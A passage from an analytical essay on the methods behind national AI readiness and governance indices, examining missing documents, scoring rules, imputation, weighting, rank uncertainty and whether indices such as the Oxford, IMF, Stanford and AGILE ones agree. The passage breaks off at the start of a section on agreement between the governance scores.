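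Compilers could also estimate how many documents their researchers miss. Suppose two people search for a country's AI rules separately. One finds 20 documents, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second person found half of the first person's documents, so the second person's 15 are probably about half of the total, which would be about 30. Together they have found 25, so about five are missing. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. The estimate will be too low if some documents are so obscure that both people tend to miss them, but it would still show which countries the researchers cover worst.

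For its survey on digital government, the OECD asks governments directly, which avoids having to search for laws and strategies. Officials know about unpublished programmes, but a government can decline to answer. The 2025 results have no data for Germany or the United States because neither took part.

### Which rules count

Even a researcher who finds every relevant document has to decide which ones qualify. Zeng and colleagues publish unusually precise instructions for this choice, which show how much the score depends on the definition. One indicator records whether a country has a comprehensive national law or regulation on AI.

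| What the country has | Points |
|---|---|
| A comprehensive national AI law in force | 100 |
| A regional law, such as the EU's, that the country applies | 100 |
| A national law that has passed but is not yet in force (South Korea) | 50 |
| A national draft that the public can read | 50 |
| Plans for a law but no public draft (Indonesia) | 0 |
| A regional law still in preparation | 0 |
| AI laws passed only by states or provinces | 0 |
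| Laws on one field, such as self-driving cars | 0 (scored under another indicator) |

The rule disadvantages countries that regulate AI through voluntary codes or existing laws. Rotenberg attributes Canada's place in the top tier of the AI and Democratic Values Index to existing strengths, such as its data protection framework, rather than to a comprehensive AI law. On the AGILE indicator, Canada could score at most 50 points while a bill was under discussion. The Oxford index also accepts voluntary codes, but these are harder to score consistently. A coder can check in a few minutes whether a statute exists, but has to judge whether a voluntary code does the same job, and two coders may judge differently.

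Federal countries also lose points because state laws don't count. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, but it adds nothing to the United States' score. An executive order does count, even though the next president can cancel it, because Zeng and colleagues accept every kind of legally binding document.

Zeng and colleagues also seem to describe the American score in two ways. When explaining their method, they use the United States as the example of a country that earns 100 for having comprehensive AI rules both in force and in preparation. In their findings, they say the repeal of the 2023 executive order lowered the country's score on this indicator. Both statements can be true only if they refer to different dates. The drop is part of their explanation for why China overtook the United States, so readers need to know which date the final score reflects.

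EU members get 100 points for the AI Act, a law they made together. The score is accurate in that the Act binds all of them, but it doesn't show the differences between members, such as which authorities they have appointed to enforce it. It also overstates their lead over South Korea, which gets 50, because Zeng and colleagues published their scores in July 2025 and Rotenberg dates the enforcement of the Act's key provisions from August 2025.

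### Rules that nobody enforces

While missing documents make scores too low, counting unenforced laws makes them too high. In the AI and Democratic Values Index, four of the twelve questions, worth a third of the possible points, ask only whether a country has endorsed something: the OECD's principles, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the Council of Europe's AI treaty, and a set of resolutions by data protection authorities. Three other questions ask about implementation, which helps offset this problem, but the treatment of the OECD principles in the 2022 edition shows how loosely a coder can interpret "implementation".

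Bills are hard to score for the same reason. Rotenberg lists Canada's AI bill as "in progress" on a slide about the country's strengths, but reports on another slide that it failed in Parliament. Zeng and colleagues would give 50 points for a draft, but their instructions don't cover drafts that a parliament drops.

The Global Center on AI Governance concluded from its 2026 results that laws and strategies are spreading faster than the institutions and enforcement tools they need. It had already tried to correct for this in the 2024 edition. According to Puerta Pereira, researchers scored government frameworks and government actions separately, and the compilers then adjusted each country's scores with a coefficient, based on secondary data, to reflect how effective the measures were likely to be. This is a good idea, but if the secondary data describe the quality of government in general,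 a country's AI rules are adjusted by the same amount as its tax rules would be, and the score still doesn't show whether anybody has applied the AI rules.

A more direct method would be to require a dated example of enforcement, such as a fine, an order to withdraw a system or a published decision on a complaint, and to give half marks to a law without one. But enforcement records are much harder to find than laws, especially for outsiders, so researchers could answer this better question only in some countries, and it would probably increase the bias in favour of open governments. Compilers have to choose between this question and a shallower one that researchers can answer almost everywhere.

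### Egypt, Switzerland and the value of a plan

In the Oxford table, Egypt scores 100 on policy capacity, more than twice as much as Switzerland.

| Pillar | Egypt | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|
| Policy capacity | 100.00 | 39.00 |
| Governance | 67.50 | 89.20 |
| AI infrastructure | 47.71 | 68.97 |
| Public sector adoption | 60.07 | 73.93 |
| Development and diffusion | 47.68 | 61.41 |
| Resilience | 61.14 | 59.84 |
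| Simple average | 64.02 | 65.39 |
| Published rank | 52nd | 26th |

If the pillars had equal weights, the two countries would score almost the same. Since Switzerland ranks 26 places higher, policy capacity probably counts for less than a sixth of the total score, which limits how much a misleading result on that pillar can distort the ranking.

Iida and colleagues define policy capacity as the extent to which a government can design and implement effective AI policies in line with a clear national vision. A government must also show commitment by assigning resources and co-operating internationally. The pillar therefore measures more than whether a strategy exists. According to Iida and colleagues, New Zealand, which scores 92.00, used to be the only OECD member without an AI strategy. By that account, Switzerland and Slovakia already had strategies, so their low scores (19.00 for Slovakia)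 must reflect what the strategies contain or how well the governments fund and support them.

The pillar still doesn't seem to measure capacity in the ordinary sense. Switzerland and Libya both score 39.00. Sierra Leone scores 27.50, although Tech Labari lists it among about 34 African countries that have released no AI policy or roadmap. Rotenberg puts Switzerland in the top tier of the AI and Democratic Values Index. That index measures something else, but a country that can't design and implement policy would be unlikely to reach its top tier.

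If the policy capacity pillar measured the ability to implement policy, one would expect governments with high scores to use more AI and digital services. This holds at the extremes. Estonia scores 96.00 on policy capacity and 99.63 on public sector adoption, and no country with a 0 for policy capacity scores above 45 for adoption. In between, the link is weak. Algeria scores 65.50 on policy capacity and 26.42 on adoption, while Uganda scores 12.00 and 70.84. The comparison is imperfect because the adoption pillar also covers online public services, which a government may have built long before it considered AI. Still, "published AI policy" would be a more accurate name for the pillar than "policy capacity".

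There is a good case for counting plans as readiness. A plan is public, so anyone can check and dispute its score, and parliaments, journalists and courts can hold the government to it. It also appears years before its results do, which matters because AI changes so fast. Writing a detailed plan with a budget takes some competence, since several ministries have to agree on who does what and who pays. New Zealand's new strategy, for example, came with an expert panel and NZ$277 million for tuition subsidies and STEM research. And because strategies are easier to find than records of enforcement, counting them may compare open and closed countries more fairly than counting results would.

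A plan is still not a measure of capacity, because a government can hire consultants to write it, or write it mainly to rise in a ranking.

### Adapting the index to the country

Some critics think the global indices measure the wrong things altogether. The IDB studied seven leading indices and lists blind spots in the data and insensitivity to context among their main problems. It argues that these problems particularly disadvantage Latin America and the Caribbean, where the indices overlook strengths in digital governance. For instance, a ministry may have consulted indigenous communities in their own languages, or run a successful project through a municipality, without any document that a researcher abroad would recognise as AI policy.

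*Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA) 2025* (Soto, Durán and colleagues, 2026) presents the latest edition of a regional index produced by a United Nations commission in Santiago and a national AI centre. According to Puerta Pereira, the governance dimension of the previous edition included indicators for society's involvement in AI policy and for participation in setting international standards. The 2024 edition covered 19 countries and labelled the top third "Pioneers". The label means only that a country ranks ahead of most others in the index, so it can't be compared with a place in the Oxford table.

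The IDB proposes combining both approaches. One index would apply a common baseline to every country, and a second, adaptive one would capture capacities that depend on local context, starting with a pilot in Latin America and the Caribbean.

Whether adapting an index to each country makes its scores less comparable depends on what the compilers adapt. Changing only where researchers look, by hiring people who read Quechua or accepting municipal records, makes the scores more comparable because researchers find a similar share of the evidence everywhere. Accepting different instruments that do the same job, such as a sector regulator in place of an AI act, also helps, as long as coders use the same written test to decide what counts as doing that job.

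Letting countries choose their own weights can reverse their order in an index. Suppose an index has two indicators, lawmaking and public participation. Country A scores 80 and 50, and country B scores 20 and 95. With equal weights, A leads by 65 to 57.5. If each country instead gives 70% of the weight to the indicator it considers more important, lawmaking in A and participation in B, then B leads by 72.5 to 71. Each total may fairly describe how well the country meets its own goals, but ranking the totals makes no sense because they use different weights. An index whose weights vary by country should therefore be published without a table of ranks.

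## Missing data, weights and the making of a rank

Even an index that uses the same weights for every country depends on many decisions that could reasonably have gone another way. Its compiler puts the raw values on a common scale, fills in missing values, averages the results and sorts the countries. Each step can move a country by several places, and occasionally by dozens, even though nothing in the country has changed.

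### Putting indicators on one scale

The IMF rescales each indicator so that the lowest country in the sample gets 0 and the highest gets 1. Oxford Insights' *Government AI Readiness Index 2023* (2023) uses the same formula with different end points, according to its method annex. For all but three indicators, the minimum is zero, whatever the lowest country scored, and the maximum is either the highest possible value or the highest observed one.

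Suppose the share of households with internet access ranges from 40% to 90% across countries. With the IMF's end points, a country at 65% scores 50 out of 100 and the leader scores 100. With the Oxford end points, the same country scores 72 and the leader still scores 100. The gap is 50 points in the IMF index and 28 in the Oxford index, so the indicator separates these countries almost twice as much in the IMF index, even if its stated weight is the same in both.

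The end points can also reflect a judgement about what counts as better. Oxford Insights made two sensible judgements of this kind. It stopped counting mobile phone subscriptions at 130 per 100 people, because more than that would not be a significant improvement, and it gave full marks to countries where women make up at least half of science and engineering graduates.

Some indicators are so skewed that one or two countries would get nearly all the points. For eight of them, including supercomputers and private AI firms worth over a billion dollars, Oxford Insights first replaced each value x with log(1 + x). If the leading country has 150 supercomputers, a country with five gets 3 points out of 100 on the raw scale and 36 on the logarithmic scale. On the logarithmic scale, a country's first supercomputer adds 14 points, as many as the leader's last 75. That is reasonable if the first machine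 gives a government something it lacked, but much less so if total computing power is what matters.

Another choice is whether to divide by population. Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool offers both versions, and Singapore does much better on the figures per head. The right version depends on the purpose. A government that wants to hire AI engineers cares about how many there are per head, whereas a country's influence on the technology probably depends on the total.

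### Filling the gaps

Few countries have a value for every indicator. For its 2023 edition, Oxford Insights ranked only countries that had data for more than half of the indicators. For most indicators, it filled each gap with the average for countries in the same region and World Bank income group. Where an indicator could only be 0, 50 or 100, it rounded this average to the nearest of the three. According to *Data Critique*, the 2024 edition used the same peer groups.

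A country with missing data is therefore scored partly on its neighbours' wealth. To see how much this can matter, suppose a country averages 30 points on the 60% of indicators for which it has data, while its peers average 70 on the rest, and that, for simplicity, all indicators count equally.

| How the compiler treats the missing 40% | Calculation | Score | Place in the 2023 table |
|---|---|---|---|
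| Average of the peer group | 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 70 | 46 | 83rd |
| Left out | 30 | 30 | 155th |
| Counted as zero | 0.6 × 30 | 18 | 193rd |

Leaving missing indicators out of a country's average gives the same result as filling them with its average on the other indicators, though this is often described as not imputing. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Blavatnik Index of Public Administration 2024* (2024) takes this approach to keep the method simple. The approach avoids borrowing data from neighbours, but it assumes that a country would do as well on the unmeasured indicators as on the measured ones.

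The 2023 Oxford table included a real case much like the invented one. Nauru, a Pacific island state with about 12,000 people, ranked 79th with 46.75 points, ahead of Bangladesh, Rwanda and Morocco. More than 40% of the data behind its score was imputed. The World Bank classes Nauru as a high-income country, so its peers in the Pacific were probably Australia and New Zealand, which ranked third and thirteenth on data and infrastructure. Nauru scored 63.50 on that pillar, while Tuvalu, a nearby small island state in a lower income group, scored 49.08. Nauru dropped out of the ranking in 2024 because it had too little data. It returned in 2025 in 160th place, 85 places below Bangladesh.

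Taiwan also had more than 40% of its data imputed, and came 19th. Many of the indicators come from United Nations bodies, which generally leave Taiwan out of their statistics. Its peers would have been rich East Asian economies such as Japan and South Korea, which resemble it far more than Australia resembles Nauru. The rule probably did little harm there, so judging a score requires considering both the share of imputed data and how closely the country resembles the peers whose values were used.

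Oxford Insights named the 26 countries with more than 40% imputed data and warned that scores for the newly added Pacific states depended heavily on imputation. It also named eleven countries for which it could not fill every gap, because they had no peers or none of their peers had data. These included the United States and Canada, which it scored on the indicators they had. The United States and Canada were therefore scored by different rules from the small Pacific states in the same table.

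For a missing value, the average of similar countries is often the best available guess, but it is systematically wrong when the data are missing for a reason. A government that does not publish statistics on its digital services is probably less advanced than neighbours that do, so their average will overrate it. A secretive government may instead be underrated. Oxford Insights' *AI Readiness Index 2019* (2019) ranked China only 20th and attributed this largely to missing data points, since Chinese central and local governments were already using AI in public services.

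Other methods fill gaps with data from the country itself. Zeng and colleagues estimate missing values in the AGILE Index from a country's past trend and from indicators that correlate with the missing one. The IMF uses the most recent year with data, however old. Oxford Insights did the same for nine of its 2023 indicators and acknowledged that some values were five or more years out of date. An old value at least describes the right country, but it hides any recent progress or decline.

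The report on the 2025 edition, by Iida and colleagues, has no annex on method like the one for 2023, so it doesn't explain how the compilers filled gaps in the data. The 2024 edition excluded seven countries for lack of data, among them Monaco, Nauru and North Korea, but the 2025 table ranks all seven. Either the data improved a great deal in a year or Oxford Insights relaxed its rule for excluding countries. In the policy capacity pillar, 192 of the 195 scores are multiples of 0.5. The exceptions are Sweden (89.04), Taiwan (79.15) and Micronesia (19.92), and filling gaps with an average would produce odd figures like these. If that is the explanation, imputation affected few scores in this pillar, but we can't infer from this how much it affected the other five.

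### Equal weights are not equal

Oxford Insights described the indicators, dimensions and pillars of its 2023 index as equally weighted. It averaged indicators into dimensions, dimensions into pillars, and the three pillars into the total:

total = average over pillars of (average over dimensions of (average over indicators))

An indicator's share of the total therefore depends on how many indicators are in its dimension and how many dimensions are in its pillar. The "vision" dimension had one indicator, whether the country had a national AI strategy, and was one of four dimensions in one of three pillars. That indicator counted for 1/3 × 1/4 = 8.3% of the total, more than the index's three World Bank governance scores combined (6.1%). Spending on research and development shared its dimension with four other indicators, in a pillar of three dimensions, and counted for 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/5 = 2.2%.

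New Zealand had no AI strategy in 2023 and ranked 49th with 60.18 points. If it scored zero on that indicator, a strategy alone would have added 8.3 points and moved it to 25th. The strategy indicator counted almost four times as much as research spending because it was the only indicator in its group, and that weighting is hard to defend as a judgment of how much each matters.

For 2025, the weights of the six pillars have to be worked out from the results. Iida and colleagues print every country's pillar scores and, in the regional chapters, some of the totals. The following weights reproduce ten of those totals to within 0.01 points, from the United States at 88.36 to Peru at 56.52:

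total = 0.10 × policy capacity + 0.25 × AI infrastructure + 0.15 × governance + 0.15 × public sector adoption + 0.25 × development and diffusion + 0.10 × resilience

They also fit the totals that the press reported in December 2025 for the Philippines and Lebanon, when both countries had different pillar scores. Twelve matches with six unknown weights are unlikely to be a coincidence, but the figures are still inferred.

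Half of the total therefore comes from AI infrastructure and the strength of the AI sector, and 35% from policy capacity, governance and resilience, the three pillars closest to governing AI. The table shows how seven countries fare if all the pillars count equally, and if only those three count.

| Country | Published weights | Six pillars, equal weights | Policy capacity, governance and resilience only |
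|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1st (88.4) | 1st (87.7) | 10th (84.4) |
| France | 2nd (80.8) | 2nd (83.0) | 9th (85.4) |
| Singapore | 7th (76.4) | 9th (78.5) | 17th (79.9) |
| China | 8th (76.3) | 12th (77.2) | 6th (87.0) |
| Denmark | 11th (74.7) | 5th (80.0) | 1st (92.2) |
| Estonia | 21st (69.6) | 14th (75.1) | 12th (83.5) |
| Poland | 24th (69.1) | 16th (73.9) | 8th (85.6) |

Estonia, Denmark and Poland gain from equal weights because they have excellent digital government or policy and comparatively small AI industries. Countries with the opposite profile lose, with the United Arab Emirates falling from 19th to 25th and Switzerland from 26th to 38th. The last column is a better guide than the published ranking to which governments are best prepared to regulate AI.

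A plain average gives some pillars more influence than others, because a pillar's effect on a ranking depends on how widely countries' scores are spread as well as on its weight. On policy capacity, the middle half of countries spans 64.5 points, from 12 (the 49th-lowest score) to 76.5 (the 49th-highest). On AI infrastructure, it spans 21.9 points, from 33.2 to 55.1.

| Pillar | Spread of the middle half | Effect with published weights | Effect with equal weights |
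|---|---|---|---|
| Policy capacity | 64.5 | 6.5 points | 10.8 points |
| AI infrastructure | 21.9 | 5.5 points | 3.7 points |

With the published weights, policy capacity separates these countries slightly more than infrastructure does, although its weight is less than half as large. With equal weights, it would separate them about three times as much as infrastructure. Since this pillar mostly reflects published plans, it was probably right to give it a low weight. In the AGILE Index, Zeng and colleagues report relatively wide disparities between countries on the level of AI development and on governance instruments. If the index's four pillars have similar weights, these two will also have the most influence on the order of the 40 countries.

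Small changes in weight can reverse the order of countries with close scores. China leads Denmark by 1.5 points overall in the Oxford table. It is 19 points ahead on infrastructure and 36 points behind on public sector adoption. Lowering the weight on infrastructure from 25% to 22.2% and raising the weight on adoption from 15% to 17.8% would put the two countries level. No theory of AI readiness is precise enough to justify one set of weights over the other.

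Weights also imply a rate of exchange. In a weighted average, a country can make up for any weakness with enough strength elsewhere, and in the Oxford index one point lost on infrastructure costs as much as two and a half points gained on resilience. Compilers who reject that kind of trade can use a geometric average:

total = x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × x₆^w₆

With two equally weighted pillars, scores of 90 and 10 give an arithmetic average of 50 and a geometric average of 30, while scores of 50 and 50 give 50 either way. The geometric average penalizes uneven scores, which fits the idea that good laws are of little use without officials to apply them. However, a single zero makes the geometric average zero, so the eighteen countries with 0 on policy capacity in the Oxford table would all tie for last place, however good their networks or regulators. A compiler can avoid this by setting a minimum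 score above zero, but the choice of minimum then affects how those eighteen rank.

### One year, two tables

The correction of the 2025 Oxford table is useful evidence of how easily a ranking changes, because the December and January versions cover the same year and countries and, as far as the printed totals show, use the same weights.

Cruz (2025), in *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index*, reported the December ranks of 17 Asia-Pacific countries. Thirteen of these countries have a different rank in the corrected table, and the average move across all 17 was about three places.

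| Country | December 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| France | 3rd | 2nd |
| South Korea | 8th | 5th |
| China | 6th | 8th |
| United Arab Emirates | 23rd | 19th |
| Taiwan | 26th | 31st |
| Philippines | 49th | 43rd |
| Vietnam | 57th | 45th |
| Kazakhstan | 60th | 58th |
| Lebanon | 113th | 117th |

The errors affected some pillars of the index more than others. The press printed December pillar scores for the Philippines, South Korea and Lebanon. For all three, policy capacity and public sector adoption stayed the same to the second decimal after the correction, while infrastructure, development and diffusion, and resilience all changed. The largest correction in these three countries' scores was to the Philippines' governance score, which rose from 70.84 to 83.34. That increase accounts for about two thirds of the rise in the country's total, from 57.76 to roughly 60.5.

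By January, governments and newspapers had already drawn conclusions. South Korea had been third in the 2024 edition, and Asia Business Daily's *Policy Leadership but Infrastructure Falls Short... Korea's AI Readiness Overtaken by China* (2025) attributed its fall to eighth to weak computing infrastructure, on which it ranked 17th. Within weeks, the corrected table contradicted the headline, placing South Korea 13th on infrastructure and three places ahead of China overall, though the advice to invest in computing may still be good.

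Egypt's communications ministry compared both the country's rank and its score with 2024. According to Cairo Governorate's *Egypt tops Africa in Oxford Insights Government AI Readiness Index 2025*, Egypt had climbed from 65th to 51st and from 55.6 points to 57.5. The corrected data raised its score to about 59.1 points but lowered its rank to 52nd. Neither comparison with 2024 means much, because the method had changed.

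### China's fifteen places

Over the same period, China ranked 20th in the index in 2019, 16th in 2023, 23rd in 2024 and 8th in 2025. Changes in its policies could not easily explain a fall of seven places in one year and a rise of fifteen in the next. These swings look more like the result of unstable measurement than of real changes in readiness.

China may well have improved. Iida and colleagues point to its domestic chips, strong open models and a research output equal to that of the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union combined, all of which any reasonable index should credit. But the index also changed in ways that would help a country like China. China ranks 97th on public sector adoption, the 2025 pillar closest to the old question about AI in public services. It ranks second on infrastructure and second on "development and diffusion", two pillars that together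 make up half of the new total.

This does not show that the new weights caused the rise, because the old index also gave a lot of weight to technology. One of its three pillars covered the technology sector and another covered data and infrastructure. But its indicators were different. The 2023 edition counted trade in technology goods per head and users of the American platform GitHub per thousand people, which put a country of 1.4 billion people with its own platforms at a disadvantage. By scoring only the indicators that appear in both editions, Oxford Insights could estimate how much of the rise came from replacing indicators like these.

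Missing evidence also makes the ranks uncertain. If China scored 79.23 on public sector adoption, as South Korea did, instead of 49.02, its total would rise by 4.5 points to 80.8, level with France in second place. A single pillar for which outsiders can see little evidence could therefore change China's rank by five or six places.

### From one rank to a range

Since each step allows several defensible choices, a compiler can try them all and report how far the ranks move, which is called an uncertainty analysis. Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola set out this approach in 2005 and applied it to the United Nations' Technology Achievement Index, and the OECD's 2008 handbook recommends it.

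1. The analyst lists the choices and the reasonable options for each, such as three ways of filling gaps, two ways of rescaling, two ways of averaging, and a range for every weight.
2. A computer picks one option for each choice at random, draws a set of weights, and recalculates the whole index.
3. It repeats this several thousand times and records every country's rank each time.
4. The analyst reports each country's median rank and the range that contains, say, 90% of its ranks.

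A sensitivity analysis then shows which choice matters most. For each choice, the analyst fixes one option, averages a country's rank over all the runs that used it, and does the same for the other options. The share of the variation that the choice explains is

S = variance of these averages / variance of the rank over all runs

An S of 0.6 for imputation would mean that the method of filling gaps by itself accounts for 60% of the variation in the country's rank. S will differ between countries. The imputation rule must have mattered far more than the weights for Nauru in 2023, while the weights probably matter most for Denmark in 2025.

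The effect of the weights alone on a comparison between two countries can be calculated without a simulation. If every possible set of six weights is equally likely, Denmark beats China in 64% of cases. Some of these sets are absurd, because they give nearly all the weight to a single pillar. If every pillar must have at least a twelfth of the total, Denmark wins 79% of the time. China ranks above Denmark in the published index, but most alternative weights would reverse that order. The United States beats France in 83% of all cases and in 98% with the same minimum. It would keep its first place under almost any reasonable change in the weights, provided that the index still covers all six pillars.

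These percentages describe how much a result depends on the compiler's preferences, not the probability that one country is really more ready than the other. They also leave out errors in the pillar scores, which the standard errors of the World Bank indicators, for example, are meant to capture. A full analysis would include both sources of uncertainty and give wider ranges.

The results of an uncertainty analysis also depend on which options the analyst includes. Ranks will look stable if the analyst allows only a narrow range of weights, and less stable than they are if the analyst includes methods that nobody would choose. Like the 47 recalculations by Adeleke and colleagues, an uncertainty analysis cannot detect a mistake that every version shares.

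In *The Tyranny of International Index Rankings* (2012), Høyland, Moene and Willumsen treated the scores behind the Human Development Index, the World Bank's Doing Business index and Freedom House's ratings as estimates with a margin of error. They concluded that rankings emphasise differences between countries that are mostly similar. Their criticism applies fairly strongly to the Oxford table, where less than one point separates the Netherlands in fourth place from China in eighth.

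Publishers of AI indices have adopted parts of this. The OECD describes how it fills gaps, rescales, weights and averages its data in a technical paper, which at least lets outsiders repeat the calculation with other choices. Stanford's tool takes its default weights from a panel of experts and allows users to set their own. Users can then see how a country's rank changes with the weights, which a printed table would not show, though few people will try more than a handful of combinations. Portulans Institute's *Network Readiness Index 2025* (2025), a broader index of digital technology whose earlier editions supplied indicators to the Oxford index, includes an appendix by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which audits composite indices. The Oxford table for 2025 gives each country a single rank and no range.

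Zeng and colleagues rank the 40 countries in the AGILE Index and also sort them into three tiers. Tiers discourage readers from making much of the gap between ninth and tenth place, but, like a top-ten cutoff, they can separate countries whose scores are almost equal. Giving each country a range of ranks avoids this, because two countries with almost equal scores would have nearly the same range.

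## Do the indices agree with one another and with outcomes?

When organisations build indices separately, from different data, and still rank countries in much the same order, the indices probably measure something real. Psychologists call this agreement convergent validity. Two studies have looked for it among AI indices, and their findings at first seem to contradict each other.

In the IDB study, first released as a university working paper in November 2025, Eduardo Levy Yeyati compared the Oxford, IMF and Stanford indices, Tortoise Media's Global AI Index and the OECD's Going Digital toolkit, which covers digital technology in general. The average correlation between the five was 0.47. Adding the AGILE Index and the 2024 Global Index on Responsible AI lowered it to 0.33. For Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues' five sources, by contrast, Cronbach's alpha was 0.93.

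Part of the contrast comes from the choice of statistic. Alpha depends on the number of measures, *k*, as well as on their average correlation, *r*:

α = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

The first component accounts for at least (1 + (k − 1)·r) / k of the variance. These formulas put both sets of results on the same scales.

| | Levy Yeyati, five indices | Levy Yeyati, seven indices | Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues, five sources |
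|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation | 0.47 | 0.33 | About 0.7 |
| Cronbach's alpha | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Share of the first component | At least 58% | At least 43% | About 76% |

Five indices that correlate at only 0.47 still have an alpha of 0.82, which many researchers would call good. Compared as correlations, the studies' results are 0.47 and about 0.7, a large gap but much smaller than the one between 0.47 and 0.93.

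### Which countries are in the sample

The Oxford and IMF indices are the only pair that both studies compare, and both found them highly correlated, at 0.93 in Levy Yeyati and 0.86 in Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues. Levy Yeyati treats the Oxford index as a measure of readiness (the capacity to adopt AI now) and the IMF index as a measure of preparedness (the capacity to adapt to the disruption AI brings), but the two indices rank countries similarly despite this difference.

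Oxford and the IMF also cover most of the world. Tortoise scores 83 countries, the OECD toolkit 44, the AGILE Index 40 and Stanford 36, and these four leave out most poor countries. Nine of the ten pairs behind the average of 0.47 include at least one of the four. An invented example with eight countries shows why leaving out poor countries matters.

| Country | Index 1 | Index 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 85 | 75 |
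| B | 80 | 85 |
| C | 75 | 70 |
| D | 70 | 80 |
| E | 35 | 25 |
| F | 30 | 35 |
| G | 25 | 20 |
| H | 20 | 30 |

The correlation between the two indices is 0.95 across all eight countries, but exactly zero among the four rich ones, A to D, and among the four poor ones. Both indices separate rich from poor perfectly, but a rich country's place among the rich on one index doesn't help predict its place among them on the other.

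Real indices fall between these extremes. If two indices correlate at *r* in a wide sample, and their errors are equally large in a narrow one, the correlation in the narrow sample is

r′ = 1 − (1 − r)·(S/s)²

where *S* and *s* are the standard deviations of the scores in the wide and narrow samples. Two indices that correlate at 0.86 worldwide would correlate at only 0.44 across countries whose scores are half as spread out. That is about the average that Levy Yeyati found, and it requires no index to be any less accurate than before.

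Sample range cannot explain everything, because some pairs with short lists agree well. Tortoise and Stanford correlate at 0.88, while Tortoise and the OECD toolkit correlate at 0.05. Tortoise and Stanford both give higher scores for a large AI industry and strong research, while the OECD toolkit mostly covers how people and firms use digital technology. The United States probably also raises the 0.88 correlation. It scores 100 on Tortoise, where China is second with 54, and 75 on Stanford, where China is second with 35. One country so far ahead on both lists can produce a high correlation even if the two lists order the other countries quite differently.

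Agreement should also be low between an index of AI development and an index of AI governance, two types that Puerta Pereira groups separately. For formative indices, a low correlation may only mean that the compilers chose different indicators.

### Shared ingredients

Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues used a wide sample, which raises agreement, and some of their sources contain the same data. They used the IMF index, the 2023 Oxford Insights index, the UN's index of online government, the number of fixed broadband subscriptions per 100 people, and a composite that they built from Stanford's figures. The IMF index already includes the broadband measure that they also used as a separate source. The UN index combines online services with telecommunications infrastructure and human capital, which the Oxford and IMF indices also measure. Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues acknowledge this overlap and say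 that it explains some of the agreement.

The effect of a shared indicator on the agreement between two indices depends on how closely the other indicators are related. Suppose each index averages ten equally weighted indicators, and any two different indicators correlate at ρ.

| Correlation between indicators (ρ) | Indices with no shared indicator | Indices with four shared indicators |
|---|---|---|
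| 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

In a worldwide sample, nearly everything rises with wealth, so ρ is fairly high. The two indices would correlate at about 0.8 even if they shared no indicators, and sharing four raises the correlation only a little. Among rich countries, ρ is much lower, and sharing four indicators nearly doubles the correlation. The overlap is therefore a modest problem for the claim that the indices separate advanced countries from poor ones, but a serious problem for anyone who cites two indices as independent evidence that Denmark is ahead of Germany.

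Stanford's own tool scores only 36 countries, whereas the Stanford composite, made from private investment, publications, skills and policy initiatives, has to cover about 149. Many small and poor countries have almost no private AI investment and few publications, so they would cluster near zero. Having many countries near zero on one source and low on the others also raises the correlation.

### Repeated rows and other errors

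The lower figures also have problems. In notes to a comparison of Latin America and the Caribbean with the rest of the world, Levy Yeyati gives the Oxford sample as 58 countries in the region and 306 elsewhere. That is a total of 364, but the world has fewer than 200 states. The totals for the Global Index on Responsible AI, the OECD toolkit and the AGILE Index are 274, 88 and 78, although the paper gives their coverage as 138, 44 and 40. All four totals are almost exactly double the true number, so most countries probably appear twice in the underlying spreadsheet. For the OECD toolkit, Levy Yeyati acknowledges "some repeated entries for robustness" in the notes.

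If every country appears twice, the correlations don't change, but the *p*-values in the paper's regressions become too small because the software counts each copy as a separate observation. Repetition is a bigger problem if it affects only one index. Levy Yeyati calculated the correlations with a spreadsheet function that pairs two columns row by row, so a repeated or missing row in one column would misalign the rows below it and pair, for example, France's score on one index with Gabon's on the other. Such errors usually push a correlation towards zero.

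The notes don't show that this happened, but the results for the Global Index on Responsible AI suggest it. Levy Yeyati reports that its total score barely correlates with the other indices and correlates at −0.44 with Stanford's. Yet its scores for government frameworks and government actions correlate at 0.71 to 0.76 with the governance sections of the Oxford and IMF indices, and its score for responsible AI capacities correlates at 0.82 with Oxford's infrastructure score. The totals of two indices are unlikely to be unrelated when their parts agree this closely.

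The average of 0.33 depends heavily on these doubtful figures. Going from five indices to seven adds eleven pairs, which must average about 0.20 to lower the overall average from 0.47 to 0.33. The 0.47 average is more reliable, though the warning about short lists applies to it.

The paper also has smaller errors that call for the same caution. It labels its Oxford scores as 2023 but lists China in 23rd place, its 2024 rank. It also states that Stanford's tool covers no Latin American country, although Brazil and Mexico are among the 36 it covers. The March 2026 IDB version gives the same 33% to 47% range in its abstract, so at least the headline figures have not changed.

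### Why India moves 61 places

Levy Yeyati also compared the ranks of single countries, measuring the gap between each one's best and worst place.

| Index (countries covered) | Estonia | China | India | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tortoise (83) | 32nd | 2nd | 10th | 1st |
| Stanford (36) | 32nd | 2nd | 4th | 1st |
| Oxford (183) | 21st | 23rd | 45th | 1st |
| OECD Going Digital (44) | 2nd | 11th | 25th | 5th |
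| IMF (174) | 5th | 29th | 65th | 3rd |
| AGILE (40) | – | 1st | 34th | 2nd |
| Global Index on Responsible AI (138) | 6th | 32nd | 25th | 5th |
| Gap between best and worst | 30 | 31 | 61 | 4 |

The paper lists the United States as 17th on Stanford's index. This must be a misprint for first, because the United States has the highest score and a rank of 17th is inconsistent with the gap of 4 that the paper reports.

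India ranks fourth of 36 countries at Stanford and 65th of 174 at the IMF. This 61-place gap is misleading because the lists differ in length. The IMF rank is comfortably in the upper half of its list, and India's worst result relative to list length is 34th of 40 on the AGILE Index. To compare ranks fairly, an analyst would first have to reduce every index to the countries they all cover and rank those again.

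The remaining differences follow a pattern in which India and China do best on indices that reward the size of a country's AI industry and research, while Estonia does best on those that measure what the average person or office can do. The IMF's infrastructure data, for example, are mostly figures per 100 inhabitants, which suits a country of 1.3 million people with excellent networks. A user who knows which of the two matters for their decision can set aside the indices that emphasize the other. The United States is in the top five on every list.

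### Agreement on governance

For questions about governance, individual sections of the indices are more useful than the total scores. Levy Yeyati correlated the sections on government and regulation.

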